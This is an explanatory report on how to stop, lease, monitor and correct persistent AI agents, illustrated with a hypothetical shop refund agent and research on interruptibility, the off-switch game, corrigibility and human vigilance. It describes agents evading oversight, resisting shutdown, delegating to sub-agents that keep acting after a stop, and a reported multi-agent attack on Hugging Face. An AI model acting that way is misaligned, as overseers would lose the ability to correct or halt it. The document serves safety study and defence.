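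2. **Schedules and queues.** The owner switches off the heartbeat, the email trigger and any program that restarts the agent after a crash, then empties the queue of held refunds. The queue needs separate attention because the program that releases refunds may use its own payment password. If the owner ended the process before this step, the schedule could start another.
3. **Processes.** The owner ends the agent's run, its background programs and any sub-agents (agents it has started to do part of its work). If the harness can save the current context as evidence within a few seconds, it should do so first.
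4. **Saved state.** The owner moves the notes, logs and checkpoints to a place where no harness will load them, and makes them read-only. Deleting them would destroy the evidence, along with the list of customers who are still waiting for an answer.

None of these steps requires the model to follow an instruction to stop. The first step can interrupt a refund, so someone has to check the payment service's records afterwards.

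The order also assumes that cancelling permissions is quick. If it takes ten minutes and ending the process takes one second, the owner should end the process at once and then work through all four steps. Summer Yue ended the process when she ran to her Mac mini. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks companies how long they would need to replace every credential and when they last actually did it. At €400 of damage an hour, a shop that needs 40 minutes to replace its credentials loses about €267 in that time.

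Cancelling an agent's passwords may not be enough if it can do harm without them, for instance by sending data to an outside website. Gulf News reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in guidance published in August that emergency controls may have to restrict an agent's network access and cut its connection to the computers that run its model.

Restoring an old backup can also undo a stop. Suppose the shop's server fails a month later and a technician restores it from a backup made before the stop. The timer, the notes and the old settings all return, and the agent starts running again at the next half hour. It still can't pay anyone, because the payment service keeps its own record of the cancelled password.

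Three US agencies published voluntary practices for this kind of incident on 16 October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practices are for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, but two also suit a shop: preserving the agent's environment as far as an investigation needs it, and confirming that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before anyone restarts the agent.

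### Checking the stop from outside

An "agent stopped" message comes from one part of the system, and another part may still be running. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military case in which an operator suspends an agent's authority to redirect shipments and the main interface confirms the order. A second agent, to which the first had delegated work, keeps changing shipments through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them safely.

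The owner therefore needs evidence from systems that the agent doesn't control:

| Step | Check from outside the agent | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Try the old password and access keys from another computer | Credentials the agent created for itself |
| Schedules and queues | List every timer and pending payment, then send an urgent test email | Jobs that another company's service is holding |
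| Processes | Look for new model calls in the model supplier's usage record | Programs that run without a model |
| Saved state | Compare the files' digital fingerprints a day later | Copies stored somewhere else |

A period without activity is weak evidence by itself that the agent has stopped. An hour covers two heartbeats, but a job that runs on the first of each month could go weeks without running, so the owner has to list the timers as well. The owner can also ask the payment service for an alert whenever anyone tries the cancelled password. An attempt three days later would reveal a copy that the stop had missed.

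Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes rehearsing a stop before an agent gets access to any real system. In a "stand-down drill", an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped acting and can no longer reach the organisation's systems. The drill has to include agents working as a team, because testing one agent at a time can miss what several can do together.

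Tsipursky describes a more detailed version in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including a pending notification and a queued account update, then withdraws the agent's permission halfway through. Someone then independently checks whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all.

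The shop could run this drill in an afternoon with a copy of the agent, a simulated payment service and ten invented customers. The most useful result would be the time from the stop order to the last action that took effect. Eurasia Review argues that people have control only if they can interrupt an action within the time the task allows. By that standard, a stop that takes 40 minutes is fast enough if the shop holds every refund for two hours, but too slow if it sends refunds immediately.

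Both versions of the drill are proposals, and neither includes results from organisations that have tried it. A successful drill also tests only the parts that someone thought to include. If the shop later connects its agent to a courier's booking system, the owner needs to run the drill again.

### Permission that runs out

Unlike the steps so far, which require someone to notice a problem and act, a lease ends the agent's permission unless someone renews it.

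Gray and Cheriton introduced leases in 1989 to keep a file server from waiting forever for a reply from a computer that has crashed or lost its connection. The server lets other computers keep copies of a file, and each computer must give up its copy before the server changes the file. A lease makes each copy valid only for a set time, so the server never has to wait longer than that.

The same limit applies to an agent that its owner can't reach. Let *L* be the length of the lease and *M* the longest time that an operation can take once it has started. If contact breaks off immediately after a renewal, the agent can start a last operation just before the lease ends, so:

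time from lost contact to last action ≤ *L* + *M*

Suppose that at 14:00 the owner renews a two-hour lease that lets the agent issue refunds, then loses contact with the agent at 14:01. The agent can start new refunds until 16:00. If it starts a batch at 15:59 that takes up to ten minutes, the last refund goes out by 16:09. If the agent issues five wrong refunds an hour at €80 each, the shop loses about €800 by 16:00, plus any wrong refunds sent after that in the last batch.

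This limit can fail in three ways. If the harness holds each refund for two hours and then releases it without checking the lease, refunds can still go out until about 18:00. If the agent's own computer measures the time and its clock stops, the lease never ends, so the payment service should measure the time instead. And if the agent can give a sub-agent a fresh two-hour lease at 15:59, the sub-agent can work until 17:59 and then pass on another, so a chain of three agents could act for almost six hours. Tsipursky therefore wants delegated tasks to inherit the original task's limits, which would make every sub-agent's lease end at 16:00.

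The owner should renew the lease, or a separate monitor should renew it right after checking the agent's recent refunds. If the harness renews it automatically every hour, a faulty agent keeps its permission indefinitely. If a monitor responsible for renewal crashes, the lease expires and the refunds stop. The US agencies also recommend shutdown policies for both monitor outages and misbehaving agents.

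Two older devices also act when an expected signal stops. A watchdog timer usually restarts the machine if a running program doesn't reset the timer before it reaches zero. This is useful when the agent freezes, but it would also restart an agent that the owner has just stopped, so the watchdog should be among the things switched off in the second step. A dead-man's switch acts when the signal from a person stops. On some trains, the brakes come on if the driver lets go of a pedal or handle. Both devices have to be working when they are needed. A lease has an advantage here because the payment service refuses an expired permission without anyone sending it a command.

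### Time limits written for the model

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, contains a similar rule for autonomous work. The version of 27 October 2025 requires the assistant and the user to share an understanding of what the assistant may do, what it may spend and when it must ask. It adds, "Every scope must include a shutdown timer". When the time is up, the assistant must stop acting until someone confirms a new scope. Any sub-agents must work within the same scope and respect requests to stop. OpenAI has since revised the document, so the current wording may differ.

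This rule is weaker than a lease if only the model applies it. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, and a deadline in the context can disappear in compaction like any other instruction. The *Model Spec* suggests recording the scope in a structured form, with fields such as a latest time and a maximum cost, so that the platform can enforce it. For an agent with a standing duty, the timer would also force a regular decision about whether to keep the agent. *Australian AI agents need expiration dates, not just permissions*, an opinion article in Cyber Daily, argues for such end dates. If the shop owner had set a one-month limit in March, the forgotten agent would have lost its working payment password in April instead of still having it in October.

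### What a missed renewal costs

A lease that isn't renewed expires, whether the owner has lost control of the agent or only lost a phone. Suppose the monitor tries to renew a one-hour lease every hour and 1% of its attempts fail. With 24 attempts a day, refunds stop unnecessarily about once every four days. If the lease lasts two hours and the monitor still renews it hourly, refunds stop only when two attempts in a row fail, which happens about once in 14 months if the failures are independent. Often they aren't independent; a three-hour network outage, for example, would make both attempts fail.

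A short lease that only a person can renew will expire while that person sleeps. If the owner renews a two-hour lease on refunds at 23:00 and gets up at 07:00, the agent makes no refunds for six hours. That is probably acceptable for refunds, and arguably desirable. It would be a nuisance for order lookups, so the owner could give those a week-long lease.

The loss is more serious when inaction causes harm. Suppose a lamp can catch fire and the agent is halfway through warning 200 customers when its email permission lapses. The other hundred customers keep using the lamp. For a task like this, the end of the lease should alert a person and trigger a substitute, such as a simple program that sends a prepared warning to the remaining addresses. The owner has to prepare the substitute in advance, since the agent can't help once its permission has lapsed.

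### Stopping many copies

The procedure is harder when the owner doesn't know how many agents are running. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the research organisation METR found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI says these were research systems with reduced safeguards.

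The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report and Fortune. A company can't order agents to stop before it knows they are its own. The UK's AI Security Institute was faster in a smaller case. After it detected unusual data transfers during a cyber test on 28 July, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review.

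At one minute per agent, stopping 1,200 agents by hand would take 20 hours. Stopping only the 700 that joined the attack would be a mistake, because the other 500 may have received the same messages. An operator needs to be able to cancel the permissions of the whole group at once and then restore the harmless agents one by one.

To make a stop complete and lasting, the operator needs a registry that lists each copy, the copy or agent it came from, the machine it runs on, its credentials and when its lease ends. The agent's name is not enough to identify a copy, because every copy has the same one. Zhao and Zhao note that a checkpoint can refer to passwords without including them. If the shop stores its passwords separately and issues a new one to each registered copy, an unregistered copy has all the agent's notes but can't make payments.

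The registry also lets the owner stop agents by lineage, their descent from a particular saved state. In the lamp example, a false note entered the files at 14:00, so every copy made from them after that has the note. The owner can stop those copies and leave one made at noon running, as long as the copies don't share a memory file or send each other messages. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents did exchange messages, so lineage alone would have been a poor guide to which ones were safe.

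Sub-agents can keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. On most operating systems, ending a program doesn't automatically end the programs it has launched, and stopping the parent agent has no effect on a sub-agent running on another company's computer. If the shop agent has asked a sub-agent to email 40 customers and the owner then stops only the shop agent, the 40 emails may still go out. If the sub-agent inherits its parent's lease, it stops no later than when that lease would have ended.

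Some commercial products already offer to stop agents by revoking their access rights. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026) describes one that gives each agent its own rights and links each action to a responsible person. An operator can revoke one agent's rights without affecting the others, and restore them after a false alarm. These are the vendor's claims, and the article reports no independent test. But stopping one agent leaves its sub-agents running unless the operator knows about them and stops them too.

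A larger company can do something similar with its existing cloud tools. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises IT staff to list all their agents, divide them into small groups and give each agent's work its own identity, so they can revoke its access. Another specialist says that identity should be separate from the identity of the person who launched the agent. In the shop, an agent that logs in as the owner would be awkward to stop, because cancelling its password would lock the owner out too.

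No registry covers agents that belong to someone else. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. One organisation can stop all the agents only in the first kind of system. If the shop agent has asked a courier company's agent to collect a lamp, the shop owner can withdraw the request, but only the courier company can stop its agent.

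### Stopping in a safe state

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Providers will have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure, which lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state".

JetStream's announcement is premature in saying that the Act "now requires" this. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products such as machinery. An agent that issues refunds for lamps would probably fall into neither group.

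"Safe state" is still a useful standard for the shop. If an agent emails a customer that her money is on its way and then stops before paying her, it has halted in a bad state. In a safe state, each customer has either been paid and informed or is on a list for a person to handle.

Most current US proposals concern the companies that develop the most powerful models. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require them to be able to halt their systems. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that losing access to a model could disrupt businesses overnight. Such a stop would also be incomplete for the shop. The agent couldn't choose new actions without its model, but the queue could keep releasing already approved refunds, and the next heartbeat after the model came back would restart the agent.

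Even a good technical stop is useless if nobody present is allowed to use it. According to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, Oren Perez's paper *The Law of Stop* analysed 1,213 AI incidents and found that about 80% had no usable stop. In four out of five of those, what was missing was legal authority rather than technology. The incidents cover AI in general, so the share for persistent agents may differ. But a shop can easily have the same problem. If an employee notices the wrong refunds at 20:00, but only the owner is allowed to cancel the payment password and is on a plane, the refunds will continue until the owner lands or the lease runs out.

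## What feedback and interruption teach the agent

When the owner pauses the shop agent and later lets it resume, the pause becomes part of the agent's history. An agent that adapts to feedback also adapts to oversight, and it may learn something its owner didn't intend. Suppose every refund above €100 waits for the owner's approval, sometimes for eight hours, while vouchers go out immediately. The owner wants the agent to learn which refunds are justified, but it may instead learn that vouchers close cases faster.

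### Where the lesson is stored

The lesson can affect later decisions through the context, the memory files or the model's weights. If the owner rejects two refunds, both rejections are still in the context when the model reads a third complaint two minutes later, and it may offer a voucher instead. This effect ends when the harness starts a new session, unless a summary preserves it. If the agent writes "customers get vouchers sooner than refunds" in its notes, the lesson carries over to every later run, even if the model is replaced. If the supplier trains its next model on records like these and rewards closed cases, the preference for vouchers becomes part of the weights. The owner can delete a note but can't find or remove a preference in the weights, and that preference may also affect other shops that use the model.

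Deployed agents learn through context and memory, as the tests of OpenClaw's background reading showed. Their weights normally stay fixed while they work and change when the supplier releases a new version. Suppliers use experience from deployment to train new versions, as OpenAI did when it retrained its long-running model after failures in internal use. The shop owner therefore has to watch for unwanted lessons in the agent's notes every day, and in its weights whenever the model changes.

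### When an interruption looks like part of the job

The best-known mathematical treatment of this problem concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards by trial and error. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. A box outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside, even though the person only wanted to get it out of the rain.

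When the work never ends, nothing resets this bias. Each interruption lowers the robot's estimate of the value of going outside, so it goes out less often and has fewer chances to correct the estimate upward.

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. Let π be the agent's own policy, meaning the probability that it chooses each action *a* after a history *h*. Let π_INT be the policy it must follow when interrupted, such as standing still, and let *I*(*h*) be 1 if someone has pressed the button and 0 otherwise. The agent then chooses its actions with these probabilities:

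θₜ · *I*(*h*) · π_INT(*a*|*h*) + (1 − θₜ · *I*(*h*)) · π(*a*|*h*)

The number θₜ is the chance that a press takes effect at step *t*. It has to rise towards 1 over time, but in the proofs it generally can't start at 1, because if someone always stops the agent in the same place, it never learns what it could have done there. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, its own policy eventually does as well as the best policy for the uninterrupted task. It should act as if nobody will interrupt it again.

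Whether an agent meets this condition depends on a small detail of how it learns. Both Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how much reward will follow from action *a* in state *s*. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target, where *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new state and γ is the weight given to rewards one step later:

- Q-learning's target is *r* + γ · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), which uses the best action available in the new state.
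- Sarsa's target is *r* + γ · *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), which uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if a person forced it.

Orseau and Armstrong use a small example, which fits the shop well, to prove that Sarsa and Q-learning respond differently to interruption. Suppose refunds earn the agent 1 per step but lead to a state where the owner can step in and force an action that earns 0. Vouchers earn 0.9 per step and never lead there. With γ = 0.5, refunds are worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 without interruption, and vouchers are worth 1.8. If an interruption takes effect at least half the time, refunds are worth less than 1.75. Sarsa learns this lower value and settles on vouchers, so it avoids the owner. Q-learning keeps choosing refunds because it still values the state where the owner can step in by the best action available there.

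Sarsa can be made safely interruptible with a small change. After an interruption, the modified version calculates its target with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one. Orseau and Armstrong also construct a safely interruptible version of an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run this agent.

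### What the proofs leave out

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. A shop meets neither condition. The agent can't return to the state before it emailed a customer an apology, and no owner would let it issue refunds at random to learn their effects. The result also holds only in the long run. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, a press of the button fails with probability *c*/ln *t* after *t* actions, where *c* is at most 1. With *c* = 1, the shop agent would still ignore about one press in seven after a day and one in 13 after a year. A smaller *c* makes failures rarer, but the button could still fail, so it can't replace cancelling the payment password.

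Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses descendants of policy search, which adjusts the policy directly. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. They also warn that deleting the interrupted runs from the training data is likely to introduce another bias. For example, if the owner interrupts only bad refunds and the supplier deletes those runs, the remaining records suggest that refunds always turn out well. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that if several agents train one shared model, interrupting one of them may also change what the model learns for all of them.

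A more basic mismatch with the shop is that Orseau and Armstrong assume the designer has already chosen the correct reward, so an interruption contains no information about the goal. The shop owner usually stops a refund because the agent has misunderstood the goal. The owner wants the agent to learn that this refund was wrong, but not that refunds lead to interruptions.

A harness can separate the two in memory by controlling what it writes down. After the mistaken lamp recall, "the recall covers one model only" is a useful note, while "the owner stops refunds on Friday afternoons" could lead the agent to issue refunds on Thursdays to avoid being stopped. The owner can search the notes for mentions of approvals, pauses and the owner, and delete those that describe the oversight without giving a reason for the decision. The with-and-without test for a single suspicious note also works for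 a whole history of interruptions, if the owner compares how often the agent offers a voucher with that history and without it.

Scheduled interruptions are a separate problem. If the owner pauses the agent every night at 02:00, the agent should know this so that it doesn't start a long batch at 01:55. Orseau and Armstrong want such an agent to prepare for the pause without resisting it, and suggest that this may need a completely different solution.

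### When it pays to ask

Safe interruptibility makes an agent disregard interruptions, while another approach gives it a reason to welcome them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

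Suppose a proposed refund has a 0.6 probability of gaining the shop €10 by keeping a good customer and a 0.4 probability of losing it €20. If the agent acts without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −€2. Doing nothing is worth €0. If the agent asks a person who always decides correctly, the refund goes ahead only when it would benefit the shop, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10, or €6. An agent that cares about the shop's interests therefore has a reason to keep the person's veto in place.

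That reason shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. If the refund is good with probability 0.99, acting at once is worth €9.70 and asking is worth €9.90, so asking adds only 20 cents. It also shrinks if the person makes mistakes or charges for their time. The table compares asking with the better of the two alternatives:

| Chance the refund is good | Best value without asking | Gain from asking a perfect reviewer | Gain if the reviewer errs 5% of the time | The same, at 50 cents a question |
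|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | €0 (do nothing) | €6.00 | €5.30 | €4.80 |
| 90% | €7.00 (act) | €2.00 | €1.45 | €0.95 |
| 99% | €9.70 (act) | €0.20 | −€0.31 | −€0.81 |

When the agent is 60% certain about an action, asking is worthwhile unless the reviewer is wrong more than 43% of the time. At 99% certainty, asking is worse than acting if the reviewer is wrong more than 2% of the time. As an example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

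Their own model of human error assumes that reviewers make serious mistakes less often than trivial ones. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment didn't follow that pattern, since they stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Suppose a reviewer catches bad refunds at that rate and approves every good one. At 60% certainty, asking this reviewer is worth −€0.91, so the agent would do better to drop the refund.

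For a robot whose uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the incentive to wait, Δ, as:

Δ = σ² · *E*[π′] − |μ| · Pr(*C*)

Here π′ measures how strongly the person's approval rises with the true value of the action, and *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of a well-informed veto, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the robot's expected loss if the veto were random, like a power cut. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the bell curve and the particular model of human error, which it describes as unrealistic, and shows that in general the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

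The original game happens only once and has no charge per question. An agent with a standing duty pays the charge repeatedly. If the shop agent makes 14 refunds a day and is 99% certain of each, asking a perfect reviewer about all of them costs €7 a day and saves €2.80, a loss of about €1,500 a year. At 50 cents per question, asking even a perfect reviewer saves money only if the chance of a bad refund is above 2.5%.

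But an agent that applies this rule using its own confidence will stop asking when it is overconfident. If it believes 99% of its refunds are good and the true figure is 90%, every question it skips costs the shop €1.50, or €21 a day. The owner should therefore base the rule on the error rate in a checked sample of refunds, and keep the rule in the harness.

Repetition also makes some questions more valuable than the game suggests. If the agent asks once whether a cracked lampshade counts as damage, the answer may settle the next 20 cases. But each answer also makes the agent more certain, which gives it less reason to leave the next decision to the owner. After three months of approvals, an agent that reasoned this way would see little value in the owner's veto, even if its idea of a good refund had started to drift.

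Designers can't solve this by keeping the agent uncertain forever. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence supports produces less value, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. They also note that their robot can learn about its goal only from the person who controls its off switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. The shop agent has many other sources, including customers who tell it what they think they deserve.

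### Correcting the way an agent learns its goal

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, calls interruptibility one part of corrigibility, the wider problem of building an advanced agent that lets its creators correct their mistakes. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, list four requirements. The agent must at least tolerate attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably help. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report that they have broken. When it changes itself or creates other agents, it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it.

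They had already objected to relying on uncertainty, because an agent may be unsure of its goal and still be certain about how to find it out. In their example, an agent is meant to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and its programmers expect to control it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent could investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. A shop agent that judged its work by customer ratings might similarly treat the owner's objection to its generous refunds as one low rating among hundreds of high ones.

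The off-switch game partly answers this, because its robot treats a person's decision to press the switch as evidence about what is good for that person. This depends on the robot having the right model of the person. If it wrongly believes that they press the switch at random when tired, it has less reason to wait for their decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the effects of such errors to future work.

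Soares and colleagues tried a different repair. Suppose an agent receives one score for its normal task and another for shutting down after someone presses a button. If the shutdown score is too low, the agent gains by preventing the press. If it is too high, the agent gains by causing one. They therefore examined a method called utility indifference, which adds a correction *f* to the shutdown score:

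*f* = (expected task score if nobody presses the button) − (expected shutdown score if somebody does)

With this correction, the agent expects the same total whether or not someone presses the button, and it won't give up anything, however small, to change the chance of a press. If someone does press it, the agent shuts down. But the correction has two serious side effects.

The first is that the agent also won't give up anything to keep shutdown working. If it could make a sub-agent stoppable by spending one extra cent, it wouldn't, because the correction compensates it for the harm an unstoppable sub-agent would do after someone presses the shutdown button. The shop would again have 40 emails going out after their parent agent has stopped.

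The second is an incentive to have itself switched off after bad news. In their example, the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5 if it only watches. If the agent builds a device that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected score without a press is 10. The correction gives the agent the same amount when the device presses the button. The agent therefore values building the device at 10, although the coin is no more likely to land heads.

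Soares and colleagues conclude that the shutdown problem remains open. Some later designs rank safety goals strictly above the task instead of balancing the two. This removes the trade-off, but someone must still define the safety goals correctly.

None of this means that today's shop agent is trying to avoid being shut down. The model doesn't calculate and maximise an explicit score, and Soares and colleagues say that simple agents are easy to shut down. Their argument becomes more relevant as suppliers train agents to pursue rewards over months. It also explains why they distrust penalties for deception. An agent with a reason to deceive would look for forms of deception that the penalty doesn't cover, so they would rather build one that has no reason to deceive.

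### Steering by limits

Soares and colleagues worked with agents that maximise a score. An agent could instead try to keep certain quantities within limits, as a body does with its temperature. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine of this kind, the homeostat, in 1948. It had four connected units, each with a needle that had to stay near the middle of its range. When a needle strayed too far, a switch repeatedly changed that unit's electrical settings at random until all the needles settled. The machine could recover even after Ashby reversed some of its connections.

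A modern design writes the same idea as a formula. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) measures an agent's "homeostatic deficit" as half the squared distance between its internal state *s* and a set point *s*\*:

deficit = ½ · ‖*s* − *s*\*‖²

Suppose the shop's set point is a reply time of two hours. An average of two hours gives a deficit of zero, and an average of six hours gives a deficit of 8. Answering within a minute gives a deficit of about 2, so the agent gains nothing by replying faster than the set point, whereas an agent that maximised speed always would.

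Set points can work over long periods in simple simulated worlds. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes a simulated agent that learns to regulate its internal resources and fatigue in an endless run. The resources stayed close to their set points no matter how long the simulation ran.

Silver and Sutton propose using feedback from the user to adjust the agent's reward. A neural network would calculate the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the world. For the goal "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user would then report how satisfied they were, and those reports would change how the network combined the measurements. The agent would learn mostly from plentiful measurements, while occasional human feedback would correct the reward calculated from them.

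But Silver and Sutton add that the user's feedback can be seen as the agent's overall objective, and then the objection about drugs applies again. An agent can maximise reported satisfaction by improving the shop or by sending the owner cheerful summaries. The owner would need to base the feedback on the bank account and a sample of emails from customers, which the agent doesn't write.

### Language models on long balancing tasks

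Most persistent agents run on language models, and telling a language model to keep something within limits may not be enough. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model had ten trials per task, and each trial lasted 100 steps, about as many actions as the shop agent takes in two and a half hours. At every step the model received the rules, the full history, the current values and a separate reward for each objective, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

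In the simplest balancing task, the model chose how much to add to one quantity, which then changed by a random amount between −5 and +3. The model had to keep the quantity within 10 of a target. Both models largely succeeded and added nothing when the quantity was already too high.

With two independent quantities, both models systematically tended to push one far past its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both near their targets of 100 for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second until it was 227 too high. In another, it added increasing amounts, up to 325 in a single step, and finished almost 11,000 above the target. The task gave one point for each unit added, which may have encouraged this. But near the end of that trial, an addition of 320 earned 320 points, while the penalty for the overshoot was more than 100,000 points.

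In a third task, the models had to build up two totals evenly, and each further addition to a total earned a smaller reward. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku added only to the first total from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 in one and 154 in the other. An explicit reminder to balance the totals improved the results but didn't prevent the failures.

The models' context windows were far from full, so compaction didn't cause the failures. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have started copying their own earlier actions instead of responding to the results. In a harvesting task, for example, GPT-4o mini took 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation even after the stock had reached its maximum and it could have taken more. If they are right, learning within a context can work against feedback, because 30 refunds in the transcript may prompt another refund more strongly than a falling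 bank balance discourages it. Clearing the history would break the pattern, but it would also remove whatever the agent had learned from its mistakes.

The tests are a warning, but they don't measure how often current agents fail. Both models were small and are now old, and the paper's February 2026 revision still covers only these two. Some trials went well throughout, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish their logs but no overall failure rates. The shop owner could run a similar test cheaply by asking the current model to keep both the refund total and the number of open cases within limits for several hundred simulated steps. A 20-step test would have missed the first runaway trial described above.

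The runaway trials are another reason to let the harness, not the model, enforce any limit on real money.

### A state to defend

A set point removes one reason for an agent to resist correction, because an agent that has reached its target gains nothing from more money, time or computing power. But it can also create another. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote their co-author Stuart Russell on why a robot with any task has a reason to stay switched on: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same applies to an agent that has to keep the coffee at a set temperature. Ashby's homeostat compensated for a reversed connection as it did for other disturbances, and an agent built on the same principle could respond to its owner's correction in the same way.

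Whether an agent has a reason to avoid being paused depends on whether it can meet its goals while paused. A paused agent still meets a limit such as "no more than ten refunds an hour", but a long pause violates a requirement such as "answer every customer within two hours". An agent with only upper limits has no reason to avoid a pause, but it also has no reason to do any work, so a useful agent needs at least one goal that a pause will interfere with.

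The owner could tell the agent that delays during a pause don't count. That resembles the correction in utility indifference and may bring back one of its faults. An agent that has fallen far behind would have a reason to get itself paused, because the delay during the pause wouldn't count against it. It would be better to have the agent answer the emails in front of it and leave the two-hour target to the harness, which can alert a person when customers have waited too long.

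Internal set points need more caution. In the *EILS* design, high "stress" raises the learning rate, so the agent changes fastest when things are going badly. If interruptions raised its stress, it would change fastest just after its owner stepped in, when the owner most needs to predict its behavior. The owner should be able to freeze learning during a correction, and should store the set points where the agent can't change them.

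Pihlakas and Kuriakose's tests include no pauses, so they can't show whether a language model defends a set point. The shop could test this by running two copies of its agent on a simulated mailbox. Both would have ceilings and a list of emails to answer, but the second would also have to keep the average reply time below two hours. The owner would pause both at irregular times for a simulated week. If only the second began to schedule extra wake-ups or offer vouchers to avoid waiting for approval, the reply-time requirement would be the likely cause.

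## The people who watch and answer

Approvals, alarms and renewals all depend on a person looking at what the software shows and deciding correctly. Unlike its owner, the shop agent works at the same pace all night. Research on how people watch machines suggests that the owner will miss things during the day too.

### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. Despite extensive training and good reason to concentrate, they missed more signals the longer they watched, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his Clock Test, which he described in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a dial and reported its occasional double steps. Their accuracy fell by about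 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session.

Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review the 75 years of research that followed. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Observers may get worse at telling signals from background, they may want stronger evidence before they report a signal, or they may stop looking for a while.

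If observers become reluctant to report signals because signals are rare, making them more frequent should help. The National Academies chapter reports that people who had trained with frequent signals later did better even when signals became rare. A company could mix invented bad refunds into a reviewer's queue and tell the reviewer afterwards which ones they missed. The expected benefit is inferred from simple laboratory tasks, but the company could also use the invented refunds to measure how many bad refunds the reviewer catches.

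Reviewing an agent's work differs from watching a dial. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* notes that many laboratory tasks are boring and undemanding, so it is unclear how well their results apply to an office. Experiments with more complex tasks have had mixed results. In one, people who watched three displays at once got worse from the first signal. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, though their detection was far from perfect throughout. Security analysts, who investigate long lists of alerts about network traffic, do work closer to reviewing an agent. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes this work as tedious and says that most of the alerts are false.

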